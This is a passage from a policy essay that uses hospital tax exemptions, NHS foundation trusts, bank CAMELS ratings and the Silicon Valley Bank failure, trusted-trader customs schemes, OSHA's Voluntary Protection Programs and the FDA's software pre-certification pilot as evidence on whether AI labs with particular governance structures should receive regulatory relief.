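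The claim that hospitals provide community benefits worth at least as much as their tax relief holds up less well for individual hospitals. The Congressional Research Service cites a study in which 80% of hospitals spent less on community benefits in 2021 than their tax relief was worth. KFF cites another study, covering 2011 to 2018, that put the share at about 19%. The size of this gap suggests that the result depends heavily on what researchers count.

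To decide whether the legal form deserves relief, a regulator needs to compare nonprofit hospitals with taxed ones, which provide some of these benefits too. *Despite tax breaks, nonprofit hospitals not matching charity care of for-profit counterparts*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a study of 2018 data in which nonprofits spent $2.30 of every $100 on charity care and for-profits spent $3.80. However, the two kinds of hospital differ in size and location. Another study, summarised by the Congressional Research Service, adjusted for those differences and for teaching status, and found no statistically significant gap overall. Small nonprofits gave more charity care than small for-profits, but among large hospitals the for-profits gave more.

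The hospitals' broader definition of benefit does not make the comparison much more favorable to nonprofits. *Evaluation of Unreimbursed Medicaid Costs Among Nonprofit and For-Profit US Hospitals* found that losses on Medicaid patients, which it describes as the largest component of community benefit, were a similar share of expenses at nonprofit and for-profit hospitals. Nonprofits may well do more research and training, and the nursing home studies gave them a modest advantage in quality of care. But on the two measures that researchers have compared most directly, tax-exempt hospitals do not seem to provide much that taxed hospitals don't.

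The official reviews would not settle the matter. Congress requires the IRS to review each exempt hospital's community benefits at least every three years. Officials do this from tax returns and public sources, without contacting the hospital. In 2022 the IRS narrowed the review, cutting its questionnaire from 207 questions to 17. Officials referred 64 hospitals for examination that year, and none of the 877 they reviewed in 2023.

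The IRS says that hospitals now understand the rules better and that compliance is improving. That may be true, but it could hardly explain such a sudden fall. TIGTA also found that the IRS had left 142 exempt hospitals off its review list. An AI regulator that asked fewer questions of labs with a preferred structure could see the same fall in reported problems and mistake it for evidence that the structure worked.

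A clearer standard would make the exemption easier to enforce. Texas, for instance, requires nonprofit hospitals to spend 5% of net patient revenue on community benefits, including 4% on charity care. TIGTA cites a warning that fixed quotas could lead hospitals to favour spending that counts towards the quota over what their community most needs. A quota also changes the basis for relief, because a hospital then earns its exemption through its spending rather than its legal form.

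### NHS foundation trusts

England has come closer than the United States to McDonnell and Rozenshtein's proposal. In 2003 Parliament created a legal form for National Health Service (NHS) hospitals, called the foundation trust, and gave hospitals that adopted it more freedom from central control. The statute describes a foundation trust as a "public benefit corporation", but unlike the Delaware form, it has no shareholders.

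Local residents, patients and staff can become members of a foundation trust. These members elect most of the council of governors, which appoints the chair and the other non-executive directors. Ministers lost the power to give these hospitals orders. Foundation trusts could also keep their surpluses, and they could borrow and sell property more freely than ordinary NHS trusts.

The entry test covered much more than legal form. At first, only hospitals with the top performance rating could apply. Applicants needed the health secretary's support and then had to satisfy Monitor, an independent regulator, that they were legally constituted, well governed and financially viable. Monitor studied each applicant's accounts and plans and questioned its board, a review at least as thorough as most regulators would give an AI lab's governance.

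On 1 February 2008 Monitor approved Mid Staffordshire, which ran a hospital in Stafford. Within weeks the Healthcare Commission, which inspected the quality of care, began investigating the hospital's high death rates. It reported in 2009 that the emergency department and wards were short of nurses, and that receptionists with no clinical training had assessed arriving patients. A later inquiry heard that staff had left patients without water or in soiled bedding.

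Robert Francis, who led that inquiry, then chaired a second into why so many public bodies had missed the problem. His *Report of the Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Public Inquiry* (2013) found that Monitor had concentrated on finance and governance and relied on others to judge the care. The health department had supported the trust's application. Like the IRS's short form, the Healthcare Commission's ratings relied largely on self-declaration. Some of the commission's staff were already worried about the trust's death rates, but Monitor did not know this when it made its decision.

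Francis also found that pursuing foundation status had done harm. The hospital's leaders put finances, waiting-time targets and their application ahead of acceptable care. In 2006–07 they set out to save £10 million and cut more than 150 posts, which made the hospital's finances look better but made its wards less safe. An entry test for AI labs could have a similar effect if it rewarded what officials can easily measure. For example, a lab might spend its safety team's time preparing for the assessment.

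Francis recommended that a single regulator oversee both governance and the quality of care, and that inspectors visit an applicant's wards before approving it. The equivalent for AI would be to test a lab's models and safeguards before relaxing any duty because of its trustees. This testing would take much of the effort that relief is supposed to save.

Mid Staffordshire also showed how hard it can be to take a status back. Monitor could replace a foundation trust's directors but could not return the trust to ordinary status. Parliament created a power to do so in 2009, then repealed it in 2012 before anyone had used it.

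The Stafford scandal is not enough to judge whether the policy failed overall, because it was a single case and care there had deteriorated before the hospital gained its new freedoms. *Autonomy and Performance in the Public Sector* (Verzulli, Jacobs and Goddard, 2018) compared changes in performance at hospitals that became foundation trusts with changes over the same period at hospitals that did not. The early foundation trusts were already strong performers, so a simple comparison would have credited their new status with strengths they already had. The study found little evidence that the status made a difference to finances, quality of care or staff satisfaction.

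This result gives some support to the case for relief. Greater freedom did not improve hospitals on average, but it does not seem to have made them worse, and central government had less to do. But the NHS kept inspecting the quality of care at foundation trusts throughout, so the study provides little evidence about what would happen if a regulator relaxed its checks on safety. It also provides no evidence that local members and governors improve a hospital's conduct.

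Over time foundation trusts lost much of their independence. In 2022, for instance, Parliament allowed NHS England, which ran the service nationally, to limit their capital spending. The government revived the idea in *Fit for the Future* (2025), its ten-year plan for the NHS. It promised strong performers more freedom to reinvest surpluses and to borrow for investment, with the first new-style foundation trusts due for approval in 2026. It aimed for every NHS provider to reach that standard by 2035.

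The revived version has a different entry test, which requires hospitals to earn their freedom through performance. After two decades of experience, the government wanted to keep the relief, but the plan proposed to drop the requirement that foundation trusts have governors, the most distinctive part of the structure.

### City preferences for benefit corporations

Two American cities have tried small programs that come even closer to granting relief for a corporate charter. Philadelphia passed a law in 2009 that offered a tax credit of up to $4,000 a year to 25 sustainable businesses, starting with the 2012 tax year. Companies could qualify through certification by B Lab, a private nonprofit that scores firms on their social and environmental record. In 2012, San Francisco approved a 4% advantage for benefit corporations, which are similar to Delaware PBCs, when they bid for some city contracts,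 so the city would treat a $100,000 bid as $96,000.

Under Philadelphia's original limits, the credit could reach only 25 companies and cost the city at most $100,000 a year. Figures on how many firms used either scheme are scarce, and neither scheme offers real evidence about how companies respond to relief. A credit of $4,000 might not even cover the legal fees for changing a company's form, so it probably went mostly to firms that were already committed. Such a small credit is hard for careless companies to exploit, but it also gives them almost no reason to change.

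## Relief granted on a supervisor's rating: banks

Unlike the officials who grant tax exemptions, who seldom see a charity at work, American bank examiners interview managers, sample loans and read board minutes before they grade a bank. An AI regulator that worked like these examiners could judge how a lab's trustees use their powers, as well as check that the powers exist.

### From a grade to relief

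The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), which coordinates the agencies that examine American banks, introduced the present rating system in 1979. The system, CAMELS, is named for its six components: capital adequacy, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Examiners grade each component from 1, the best, to 5, and give the bank a composite grade on the same scale. Most of the components rest largely on numbers, such as the share of loans that borrowers have stopped repaying. The management grade is mostly a judgement about whether the board understands the bank's risks and whether managers fix the problems that auditors find. The 1996 version of the rules tells examiners to give management "special consideration" when they set the composite, which is not an average of the component grades.

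These assessments lead to relief through two legal labels. A bank is "well capitalized" if its capital reaches fixed percentages of its assets, including 10% of its risk-weighted assets, and no regulator has ordered it to hold a specific amount. It is "well managed" if its composite grade is 1 or 2 and its management grade, where examiners give one, is also at least satisfactory. A banking group can therefore lose privileges over a 3 for management even if its finances are excellent, as the law firm Hogan Lovells' *Banking agencies propose revisions to CAMELS rating system* (2026) explains.

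A group whose banks hold both labels can become a financial holding company, which may underwrite securities, sell insurance and buy other financial firms. If it loses either label, it has 45 days to agree on a plan with the Federal Reserve. Until it holds both again, it can continue its existing business but generally needs permission to expand into new activities. If it still lacks a label after 180 days, the Federal Reserve can order it to sell its banks or give up the extra activities. A similar rule for AI might let a downgraded lab keep offering its current models but stop it from training a more capable one.

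Smaller banks can also earn longer gaps between examinations. On 10 September 2026 the agencies doubled the size limit for examination every 18 months, instead of the usual 12, to $6 billion in assets. A bank under that limit must still be well managed and well capitalized, and officials monitor it remotely between examinations, according to *Agencies Reduce Regulatory Burden for Community Banks* (2026) from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks.

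Banking law often uses size and ratings side by side, but they are separate grounds for relief.

| Lighter treatment | Depends on size | Depends on rating |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler capital test for community banks | Yes | No |
| 18-month examination cycle | Yes | Yes |
| Financial holding company powers | No | Yes |
| Freedom from the extra standards for banks above $100 billion | Yes | No |

The Federal Reserve's *Agencies finalize changes to enhance community bank leverage ratio* (2026) reports that the agencies made the community bank test easier in April 2026 by cutting the required ratio from 9% to 8%. A bank loses this kind of relief automatically when it grows past a threshold, but it loses relief based on a rating only when an examiner notices a decline and is willing to record it.

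### What examiners add to the accounts

Examiners seem to learn things about banks that the published accounts don't show. The FFIEC's May 2026 proposal to revise CAMELS (Federal Register, 2026) cited research by Correia and colleagues (2025), which found that ratings had been more informative about bank failure than balance-sheet figures alone. The agencies' own analysis found that the management grade had influenced composite ratings more than any other component, particularly in recent years. Much of what examiners add may therefore come from judging management. The findings don't prove this, because a grade can be influential without being accurate, but the earlier evidence on banks' risk officers is consistent with it.

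Supervisors' ratings go out of date quickly. Cole and Gunther (1998), in *Predicting Bank Failures*, compared them with a statistical model based on banks' regular financial reports. Once more than two quarters had passed since an examination, the model usually predicted a bank's survival better than the rating did. On that estimate, a bank examined every 12 months has an outdated rating about half the time, and a bank examined every 18 months has one about two-thirds of the time.

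Berger, Davies and Flannery found in *Comparing Market and Supervisory Assessments of Bank Performance* that bond and share markets predicted changes in large banking groups' performance much more accurately than supervisors did, except perhaps after a recent inspection. An AI regulator could not rely on markets in the same way. Anthropic's share price reflects expected profits, and a danger that would mostly harm other people might barely affect it.

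Examiners also disagree about the same bank. At many state-chartered banks, federal and state examiners alternate on a schedule that does not depend on the bank's condition. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) used this rotation to compare the grades the two groups gave. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners, who partly offset these downgrades by upgrading more often. Banks failed more often where state examiners were more lenient relative to federal examiners. The study found no evidence that state examiners were hoping for jobs in the industry. They seemed to give more weight to the local economy, and differences in resources explained some of the gap.

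If California and a federal agency took turns grading AI labs, a lab's status might similarly depend on which one was grading it. Two examiners can disagree about a bank even with the same rulebook and decades of practice, and no rulebook yet exists for grading a lab's trustees.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology start-ups and their investors. Its assets grew from about $50 billion at the start of 2018 to more than $200 billion in 2021. The bank put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. Rates then rose from 0.25% in March 2022 to 4.5% in December.

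On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank's parent company announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed more capital. Customers tried to withdraw $42 billion the next day, and California's banking regulator seized the bank the day after that. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) cites an estimated cost to the deposit insurance fund of $16.1 billion.

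SVB's overall rating was satisfactory from December 2018 to June 2022, according to JD Supra's *FRB, FDIC and GAO Release Reports*. Examiners saw faults in its management during that time. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, a chapter of its 2023 review of SVB's failure, describes a letter they sent as the bank approached $100 billion in assets, criticising how it managed credit risk and reviewed its own loans. The chapter says these concerns could have led examiners to consider a 3 for management, but they kept the grade at 2. SVB remained free to expand, and in July 2021 it completed its purchase of another bank, Boston Private.

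In August 2022 examiners finally lowered the management grade to 3 and rated governance at SVB's parent company "Deficient-1". The group no longer counted as well managed, so it faced restrictions on growth. By then its deposits, which had passed $200 billion in March, were already falling, and the restrictions did nothing about the bonds it already owned. Supervisors also began preparing an informal enforcement agreement, which took more than seven months. The bank failed before they delivered it, as bankregblog points out in *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*.

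The review blamed the bank's directors and managers first. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* also criticised supervisors for underestimating SVB's weaknesses as it grew and for doing too little to make it correct the ones they found. When the bank failed, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks. The review partly blamed a change in policy. After Congress relaxed the rules for mid-sized banks in 2018, the Federal Reserve's leaders encouraged a less assertive approach, and examiners took longer to gather evidence before acting.

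Testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023) disputed that diagnosis, arguing that examiners had been assertive enough but had concentrated on compliance processes rather than the risks that brought SVB down. There is evidence for this view. The Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics* reports that in January 2023 supervisors were still only planning to lower the bank's grade for market risk. The inspector general also found that examiners of large banks tended to focus on risk management processes and should have looked harder at SVB's bonds.

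Even so, the management grade fell at least five months before the market-risk grade, so the judgement about governance gave the earlier warning. The governance and interest-rate problems were also connected. According to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary*, SVB had breached its own limits on interest-rate risk on and off since 2017, and in April 2022 it changed its model's assumptions instead of reducing the risk.

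Some of the delay came from relief based on size, and better governance ratings would not have fixed that part. SVB did not face the extra standards for large banks until its average assets passed $100 billion. Because the threshold uses an average, a fast-growing bank's current assets can be well above $100 billion before those standards apply. A team set up for smaller banks supervised SVB during most of its growth. The inspector general found that this team had too few examiner hours and little experience with large, complex banks. The Federal Reserve was slow to staff a new team when SVB moved into the large-bank group.

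Relief based on ratings failed for a different reason. Examiners recorded serious faults but left the grade satisfactory. Signature Bank, which failed two days after SVB, followed a similar pattern. Its management was rated 2, or satisfactory, from 2017 until the day before it closed, according to Kilpatrick Townsend's *Regulators Offer Candid Assessment of the Root Causes*. Making relief depend on a grade may contribute to examiners' reluctance to downgrade, because the more a firm stands to lose, the more evidence an examiner will want. An AI regulator could reduce the problem by withdrawing relief in steps, so that a mild concern led to an earlier inspection rather than the loss of every privilege.

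### Changing what "well managed" means

The Federal Reserve uses a separate system to rate the parent companies of banks with more than $100 billion in assets, grading them on capital, liquidity, and governance and controls. The law firm Orrick lists the four possible grades as "broadly meets expectations", "conditionally meets expectations", "deficient-1" and "deficient-2". CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses Federal Reserve Revisions to Large Financial Institution Rating* (2025) explains that a company used to lose its well-managed status if it had a single deficient-1. Since the Federal Reserve revised the test in November 2025, a company loses the status only if it has two deficient-1 grades or one deficient-2.

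Federal Reserve staff argued that the old test was misleading. According to a staff memo quoted in Mondaq's *Federal Reserve Finalizes Updates to Its Large Financial Institutions Supervisory Ratings Framework*, the vast majority of large institutions had good capital and liquidity, yet about 47% were not rated well managed. A test that nearly half of these institutions fail does little to identify the worst ones. But sound finances do not prove that the governance grades were wrong, since SVB also reported healthy capital shortly before it failed.

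Campbell (2026) reported in *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system* that roughly 80% of these large banks counted as well managed by June 2026. Some banks may have improved, but the change of definition alone would have raised the figure.

Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve governor who had overseen the SVB review, voted against the change. In *Statement on Large Financial Institution Rating Framework*, Barr (2025) objected that a company could now have material weaknesses in capital planning and a deficient grade for governance and still count as well managed. The new rule also dropped the presumption that a company with a deficient-1 grade must take corrective action. He also thought the rule was unlawful, because the statute requires a satisfactory management grade where supervisors give one, and he considered the governance component such a grade. He preferred a composite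 rating, which lets supervisors weigh a company's strengths and weaknesses together.

SVB's parent company received a grade of Deficient-1 for governance seven months before the collapse. That grade alone no longer causes a company to lose its status, although the bank's separate management grade of 3 still would.

The FFIEC's May 2026 proposal would also have reduced the role of management in CAMELS. It removed the instruction to give management special consideration and dropped four of the factors examiners consider when grading it: the depth of the management team, including succession plans; the bank's response to auditors' and supervisors' recommendations; its willingness to serve its community's banking needs; and its overall performance and risk profile, which the other grades would still cover. Weak risk management would generally justify a 3 or worse only if it created "material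 financial risk". Examiners could still give a low grade for unreliable reporting, failure to safeguard assets or serious breaches of the law.

The agencies had a reasonable case. They cited research showing that banks lend less after a downgrade, so downgrading a bank over harmless paperwork could reduce lending without making anyone safer. Travis Hill, chair of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), said the aim was to shift the emphasis from a bank's processes to risks that affect its finances. Jonathan Gould, head of the OCC, supported the direction but wanted to go further. He objected, in remarks quoted by the ABA Banking Journal (2026), that the management grade had historically counted faults that other components already reflected. If he is right, the grade gives a regulator less information than it appears to.

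Rossi (2026), in *Proposed CAMELS changes would ignore time-tested warning signs*, argued that examiners who paid less attention to management would miss clear signs of future trouble. Comment letters described by Jauquet, Denson and colleagues (2026), in *Banking Agencies Propose Major Changes to How Financial Institutions Are Rated*, argued that material harm appears late and is a poor substitute for an examiner's judgement. Campbell (2026), in *Undefined 'material financial risk' in CAMELS rule draws fire*, reported that banks, credit unions and supervisors also complained that the term had no clear definition. The FFIEC accepted that managers might neglect practices that no longer affected their rating, but it expected the harm to be modest.

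SVB is a hard case for the proposal. In August 2022 its examiners had not yet understood how dangerous its bonds were. Under a materiality test, they might have struggled to justify the one early downgrade. The bank's backlog of unresolved findings would also have counted for less, because the grade would no longer have taken into account its response to supervisors.

In August 2026 the OCC and FDIC also narrowed bank supervision, telling examiners to focus on material financial risks and limiting how far back they may look (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). Hill later said the reforms would improve safety rather than water down oversight (Berry, 2026, *FDIC's Hill defends supervision and merger reforms*).

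On 4 December the FFIEC (2026) announced a final version of CAMELS that keeps the six components and focuses the grades on material risks. This version is a recommendation that each agency must adopt for itself. Newsroom America's *OCC Comptroller Gould Backs FFIEC Revisions to CAMELS Rating System* (2026) reports that the OCC expects to issue its own proposal shortly, and that its examiners will use the old system until the OCC adopts the changes.

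These reforms show that officials can change which banks qualify for relief by redefining a grade, even if no bank changes its conduct. Relief based on legal form mostly avoids this risk. Labs would have a strong reason to lobby for a softer definition, and a new government might agree with them. A legislature could write the test into the statute, but Congress did that for bank management, and the Federal Reserve and Barr still disagree about what the test requires.

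### What an AI regulator would not have

Bank supervisors made these mistakes despite advantages that an AI regulator would lack. The largest American banks have teams of examiners who work on them all year and often sit in their offices. An AI regulator could build such teams, and it would not need many because there are so few frontier developers. But it would struggle to hire people who understand the technology well enough to challenge a lab's account of it, because the labs can pay them far more.

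Banks also file accounts every quarter using common definitions. Cole and Gunther's model could outperform an old rating only because it had those figures. AI labs do not yet report safety incidents or the amount of testing they do in a common form, so a regulator would have little data to check an old rating against between inspections. Common reporting would have to be in place before inspections became less frequent.

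Researchers can test bank ratings because many banks have failed, including about 500 in the United States between 2008 and 2014. No one could test a governance rating for labs against catastrophes this way, and the break-ins of 2026 involved only four companies.

AI regulation would have one advantage over bank regulation, because a regulator could publish labs' grades promptly. Bank supervisors keep CAMELS grades confidential, partly because news of a bad one could start a run, although some of the commenters whom Jauquet and colleagues describe wanted composite grades published after 90 or 180 days. Labs have no depositors, so publishing a bad grade wouldn't carry that risk, and the damage to a lab's reputation might deter the lab from earning one even if the formal penalties were weak.

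The most serious difference between banks and labs is in how far a regulator can repair the damage after misjudging one. When SVB collapsed, the state seized it within two days of its announcement, the FDIC took over, and customers could reach their money the following Monday. The insurance fund, which banks pay for, covered the loss. A regulator that misjudged a lab could fine it or replace its directors, but could not retrieve a model that thieves had already copied. That is a reason not to relax requirements for protection against theft on the basis of a rating.

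## Relief granted for audited practice: trusted traders, safe workplaces and software makers

Bank examiners judge a whole institution, but customs, workplace and medical-device regulators have tried a narrower check of whether a firm follows particular practices, such as controlling who can reach its cargo or training its workers to spot hazards. Firms that pass get fewer inspections or faster approvals. European Union customs authorities also check whether the people who control a trader have broken customs or tax rules. None of these programmes rewards a firm for its ownership or control structure, so they don't test corporate structure as a basis for lighter regulation. They do show how well officials can verify what happens inside a company and how they respond when a trusted company fails. An AI regulator would need to do both when checking whether a lab's safety committee does its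 job.

### Trusted traders in the United States

US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) set up the Customs-Trade Partnership Against Terrorism (C-TPAT) in November 2001, after the September 11 attacks. Officials feared that terrorists would hide a weapon in a shipping container, and they could open only a small share of arriving containers. Importers, carriers and other firms can volunteer to secure their own supply chains, and in return CBP is less likely to examine their cargo. CBP has reported more than 11,000 members, which bring in about half of US imports by value.

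An applicant signs an agreement and describes its security measures, such as container seals and background checks on staff. CBP reviews the description, checks the firm's customs record and any intelligence about it, and certifies the firm if it finds no problems. Security specialists later visit to see whether the measures exist, a step called validation.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in 2005 that members received benefits before validation. Like the IRS's short form for charities, this arrangement granted relief based on what applicants wrote about themselves, although CBP did check firms' records.

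CBP responded by sorting importers into three tiers, which GAO described in 2008. Certified importers get modest relief, validated importers get more, and those whose security exceeds the minimum get the most. Tiers limit the harm from admitting the wrong firm, because a firm has little relief to abuse before anyone has visited it. The SAFE Port Act of 2006 also requires CBP to revalidate members at least every four years. CBP can withhold benefits from a member whose security falls short, and must suspend or expel one that knowingly gives false information during validation.

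The same 2008 GAO review found that CBP still struggled to make consistent decisions and to measure whether C-TPAT improved security. The measurement problem may have no good solution, because nobody can count the attacks that a container seal prevented. An AI regulator would have the same trouble counting prevented catastrophes.

GAO's *Supply Chain Security* (2017) found that CBP could not tell whether members had received the benefits it advertised. CBP had compiled figures since 2012 on how often it examined or held the shipments of members and non-members, but the data contained too many errors to settle the question. Claims from those years about how rarely CBP examined members' cargo therefore deserve little weight.

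A second database caused problems with validation. After an update in August 2015, it incorrectly changed some members' certification dates, and staff had to work out by hand which firms were due for a visit. Field offices kept their own records in different ways. GAO found that the offices were completing the required visits on time, but headquarters could not reliably confirm this. CBP standardised the records in 2017 and finished correcting members' accounts in March 2019, more than 17 years after C-TPAT began.

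### Trusted traders in Europe

The European Union's equivalent is the authorised economic operator, a status that national customs authorities have granted since 2008. One version gives access to simpler customs procedures, the other eases security checks at the border, and a trader can hold both. Applicants for either need a clean customs and tax record, reliable accounts and sound finances. They must also show professional competence for the first version and secure premises for the second.

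The European Court of Auditors' audit of the scheme, *Ovlašteni gospodarski subjekti* (2023, Croatian edition), reports 18,210 authorisations in 2022, up from 512 in 2008. Authorised traders took part in 74% of EU imports and 83% of exports in 2020. Customs officers can safely focus on the remaining trade only if the entry test keeps risky firms out.

The auditors considered the rules generally sound but found a gap in the most important one, which bars traders that have committed serious or repeated infringements. EU law does not define these terms. Bulgaria counted a customs infringement as serious if the fine exceeded 25,000 leva. The Netherlands required a crime punishable by at least four years in prison. Denmark, Spain and Ireland decided case by case, although The Irish Times' *Trusted traders scheme need more clarity, European auditors warn* (2023) reported that Ireland did well in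 the audit overall. A firm that Bulgaria would reject might therefore qualify in another member state, and its status would then be valid throughout the EU.

Authorities must also consult their counterparts in other countries where an applicant does business. If a counterpart does not reply within 80 days, the law treats the applicant as having met the conditions. Authorities in 15 countries failed to answer 94 of 1,071 such requests. If AI regulators shared information about labs under the same rule, a lab could qualify because one overworked regulator did not reply in time.

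Traders did not always get the relief they had earned. In the auditors' survey, only 60% of authorised traders had noticed fewer checks, and only 35% said customs prioritised their shipments when selecting them for a check. One country halved its checks on authorised traders, while another considered the status only selectively. Relief that firms barely notice gives them little reason to improve, as in the signalling example where relief was worth 10 and no lab adopted the structure.

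The European Court of Auditors concluded that the scheme makes trade easier and supply chains safer. The auditors based this more on how the scheme works than on measured results, because they also found that the EU had no adequate way to measure the scheme's performance. National authorities supplied figures voluntarily, and no indicator covered every country.

A trader that stops meeting the criteria can lose its status, and generally has to wait three years before reapplying. It is hard to establish how often this happens because national authorities do not consistently record every reassessment, suspension and revocation in a shared database, as they are supposed to. The European Commission acknowledged the problem in its reply to the auditors, *The Authorised Economic Operators* (2023), and said that it had been checking the quality of the data since 2021.

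The EU and the United States have recognised each other's trusted traders since 2012, so a firm that American officials have validated can get relief in Europe. The auditors found that the European Commission did not systematically check whether its partners' programmes had changed. AI labs also operate across borders and would probably ask for similar recognition. A European regulator that granted it would rely on inspections it had not carried out and might not be able to repeat.

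### Trust and Check

The EU has created a more demanding status called Trust and Check. The Commission's original 2023 proposal would give customs officials access to the electronic systems in which a trader records its compliance and the movement of its goods. In exchange, the trader faces fewer formalities and less direct intervention, and may pay duties periodically instead of at each import, according to Cyprus Mail's *Finance minister hails landmark deal to modernise European borders* (2026).

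Negotiators settled the last open issues on 26 March 2026, according to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The new customs code, the European Union's *Regulation* (2026) of 16 September, replaces the 2013 code. It is in force, but member states have 12 months to implement it. Its central shared data system will cover online shopping from July 2028 and all other trade by 2031 at the latest, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches customs overhaul with new data hub and single entry point* (2026). Trust and Check therefore has a legal basis, but it is too new to have a track record.

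Inspectors who visit a trader every few years learn only what it was doing that week. Access to the trader's own records might let them notice a decline as it happens. An AI regulator might therefore make similar access a condition of relief. It would still need staff who could interpret the data, and a firm could still leave things out of its records.

The cost of opening up these systems may also exclude the wrong firms. In *Europe Council and Parliament agree on EU customs reform*, the law firm King & Spalding expects the new Trust and Check status to favour a fairly small group of well-resourced traders. The older status will remain for everyone else. A careful small importer might be unable to afford Trust and Check, while a careless large one could buy the necessary software. This matters less for frontier developers, which are all large.

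Losing trusted-trader status could hurt a company more than never having had it. Customs authorities can suspend or revoke the status and flag the trader as high-risk, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament and EU Council decide to reform European Customs Code*. The flag resembles the Environmental Protection Agency's label for serious offenders, which seemed to deter industrial plants well beyond the effect of the accompanying fines.

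### Safe workplaces

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace regulator, has run the Voluntary Protection Programs (VPP) since 1982. OSHA takes approved worksites off its routine inspection list but still inspects them after a death, a serious injury or a worker's complaint.

GAO's *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009) describes how a site qualifies for the programs. The site must have had a safety system for at least a year with four elements: committed managers and involved employees, hazard analysis, hazard controls, and training. It must also have injury rates below its industry's average, no open enforcement action, and no wilful violation in the previous three years. Three to five reviewers then spend about four days touring the site, interviewing managers and workers, and checking injury records.

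Some reviewers are volunteers from other VPP sites whom OSHA has trained. They bring expertise at little cost, but they have an interest in protecting the programme's reputation. An AI regulator might be tempted to borrow reviewers from AI labs in the same way, since the labs employ many of the people who could review another lab.

Most sites enter at the top level, Star, which has no time limit. OSHA reviews them again every three to five years, and they submit a self-evaluation every year. Sites that still need some improvements enter at a lower level, Merit, and OSHA reviews them again every 18 to 24 months.

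OSHA officials told GAO that VPP sites had injury rates about 50% below their industries' averages, and that this was the best evidence of the programme's success. Selection alone could produce such a gap. Suppose that half the sites in an industry have 2 injuries a year per 100 workers and the other half have 6, so the average is 4. If only sites below the average can join, every member will have a rate of 2, which is 50% below the average even if joining changes nothing.

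OSHA had not compared the programme's members with similar sites outside it to separate the programme's effect from selection. It had hired the polling company Gallup to survey members about changes in their injury rates and other matters. Only 34% completed the questionnaire and nobody verified their answers, so GAO judged the results unreliable.

Selection alone does not undermine the case for relief, because low injury rates can still help identify safe sites, provided the rates are accurate and stay low.

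GAO found problems with both. Among sampled sites with usable data, 35% had reported injury rates that differed from those OSHA noted on its visits. One site had reported a rate of zero when the actual rate was 1.7. Reviewers need headquarters' permission to see medical records, and in almost 80% of cases the regional office had not obtained it. Some workers said that managers used the programme's injury limits to pressure them not to report injuries. Staff at an AI lab could face similar pressure if relief depended on reporting few incidents.

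The Labor Department's inspector general returned to the subject in December 2013. According to ISHN's *OSHA doesn't have sufficient control over VPP program*, 60% of the reported injury rates in the auditors' sample differed from the underlying documents by more than half. The auditors chose the sample by judgement rather than at random, so the figure can't be used to estimate how common such errors were across the programme.

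### Sites that stayed in

Some workers worried that sites would let their standards slip after the first review, and the injury figures suggest that some sites exceeded the programme's limits. In 2007, 12% of VPP sites had a three-year average injury rate above their industry's. One had a rate of 10.0 in an industry that averaged 2.4. Another had also exceeded its industry's average in each of the four previous years and was still a Star site.

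GAO also traced what happened at the 30 sites where workers died between January 2003 and August 2008:

| What happened to the site's membership | Sites |
|---|---|
| Stayed in until its next scheduled review | 17 |
| Stayed in on one-year conditional status | 5 |
| Withdrew voluntarily | 5 |
| Awaited the end of OSHA's investigation | 3 |

OSHA had expelled none of the 17 sites where the deaths occurred. Automatic expulsion would be harsh, because a fatal accident can happen at a well-run site. But one site had three separate deaths in about five years, and another kept its Star status after receiving ten citations related to a death, seven of them for serious violations. The programme's files had no record of what regional staff did after any of the deaths, so headquarters could not have known whether they had reconsidered a site's membership.

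The inspector general's later report found that 13% of participants had stayed in VPP despite above-average injury rates or citations for breaking safety rules. OSHA's policy let sites with high injury rates remain for up to six years, according to Safety+Health's *OSHA's VPP controls are insufficient*. OSHA replied that it had generally followed its policies and that most VPP sites had exemplary safety systems. The 13% figure is consistent with that reply, but it also means about one site in eight had relief it arguably no longer deserved.

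OSHA had reasons not to scrutinise members closely. Its leaders wanted the programme to grow and gave regional offices targets for new sites, which rose from 125 in 2003 to 279 in 2008. Membership more than doubled in that time, from 1,039 sites to 2,174. In 2008 OSHA made the injury test easier to pass by letting a site compare itself with its industry's average from any of the three latest years. An internal review, OSHA (2011), described staff as "committed to the belief that VPP is effective", and this commitment may have made it harder for them to conclude that a member no longer belonged.

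Growth also weakened one of the main arguments for relief, that it frees officials to focus on riskier firms. GAO warned that running VPP took staff away from other workplaces. To save effort, two regions tried shorter reviews of only one or two of the four elements of a site's safety system. OSHA dropped these reviews after finding that the elements depended too much on one another to judge separately. A regulator that looked only at a lab's safety committee, without examining the staff who supply its information, would probably have the same problem.

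### The FDA's attempt to certify software makers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) came closer to McDonnell and Rozenshtein's idea of easing safety testing for well-governed labs. In July 2017 it began a pilot called Software Precertification, or Pre-Cert, to test whether appraising a company could replace part of the review of its products. The pilot covered software that is a medical device in its own right, such as an app that detects irregular heartbeats.

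Developers update this kind of software often, and the FDA thought that device law from 1976 suited it badly. The agency assumed that companies with rigorous development processes make safer software. It also noticed that much of what reviewers read about those processes is the same for every product a company submits. If the assumption was right, the FDA could examine the processes once, monitor them, and spend less time on each product. A regulator could apply the same reasoning to an AI lab that releases several models a year.

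Nine organisations took part, from Apple, Samsung and Roche to Tidepool, a small nonprofit that makes diabetes software. The FDA stopped at nine because a federal agency needs White House approval to ask ten or more people or companies the same questions.

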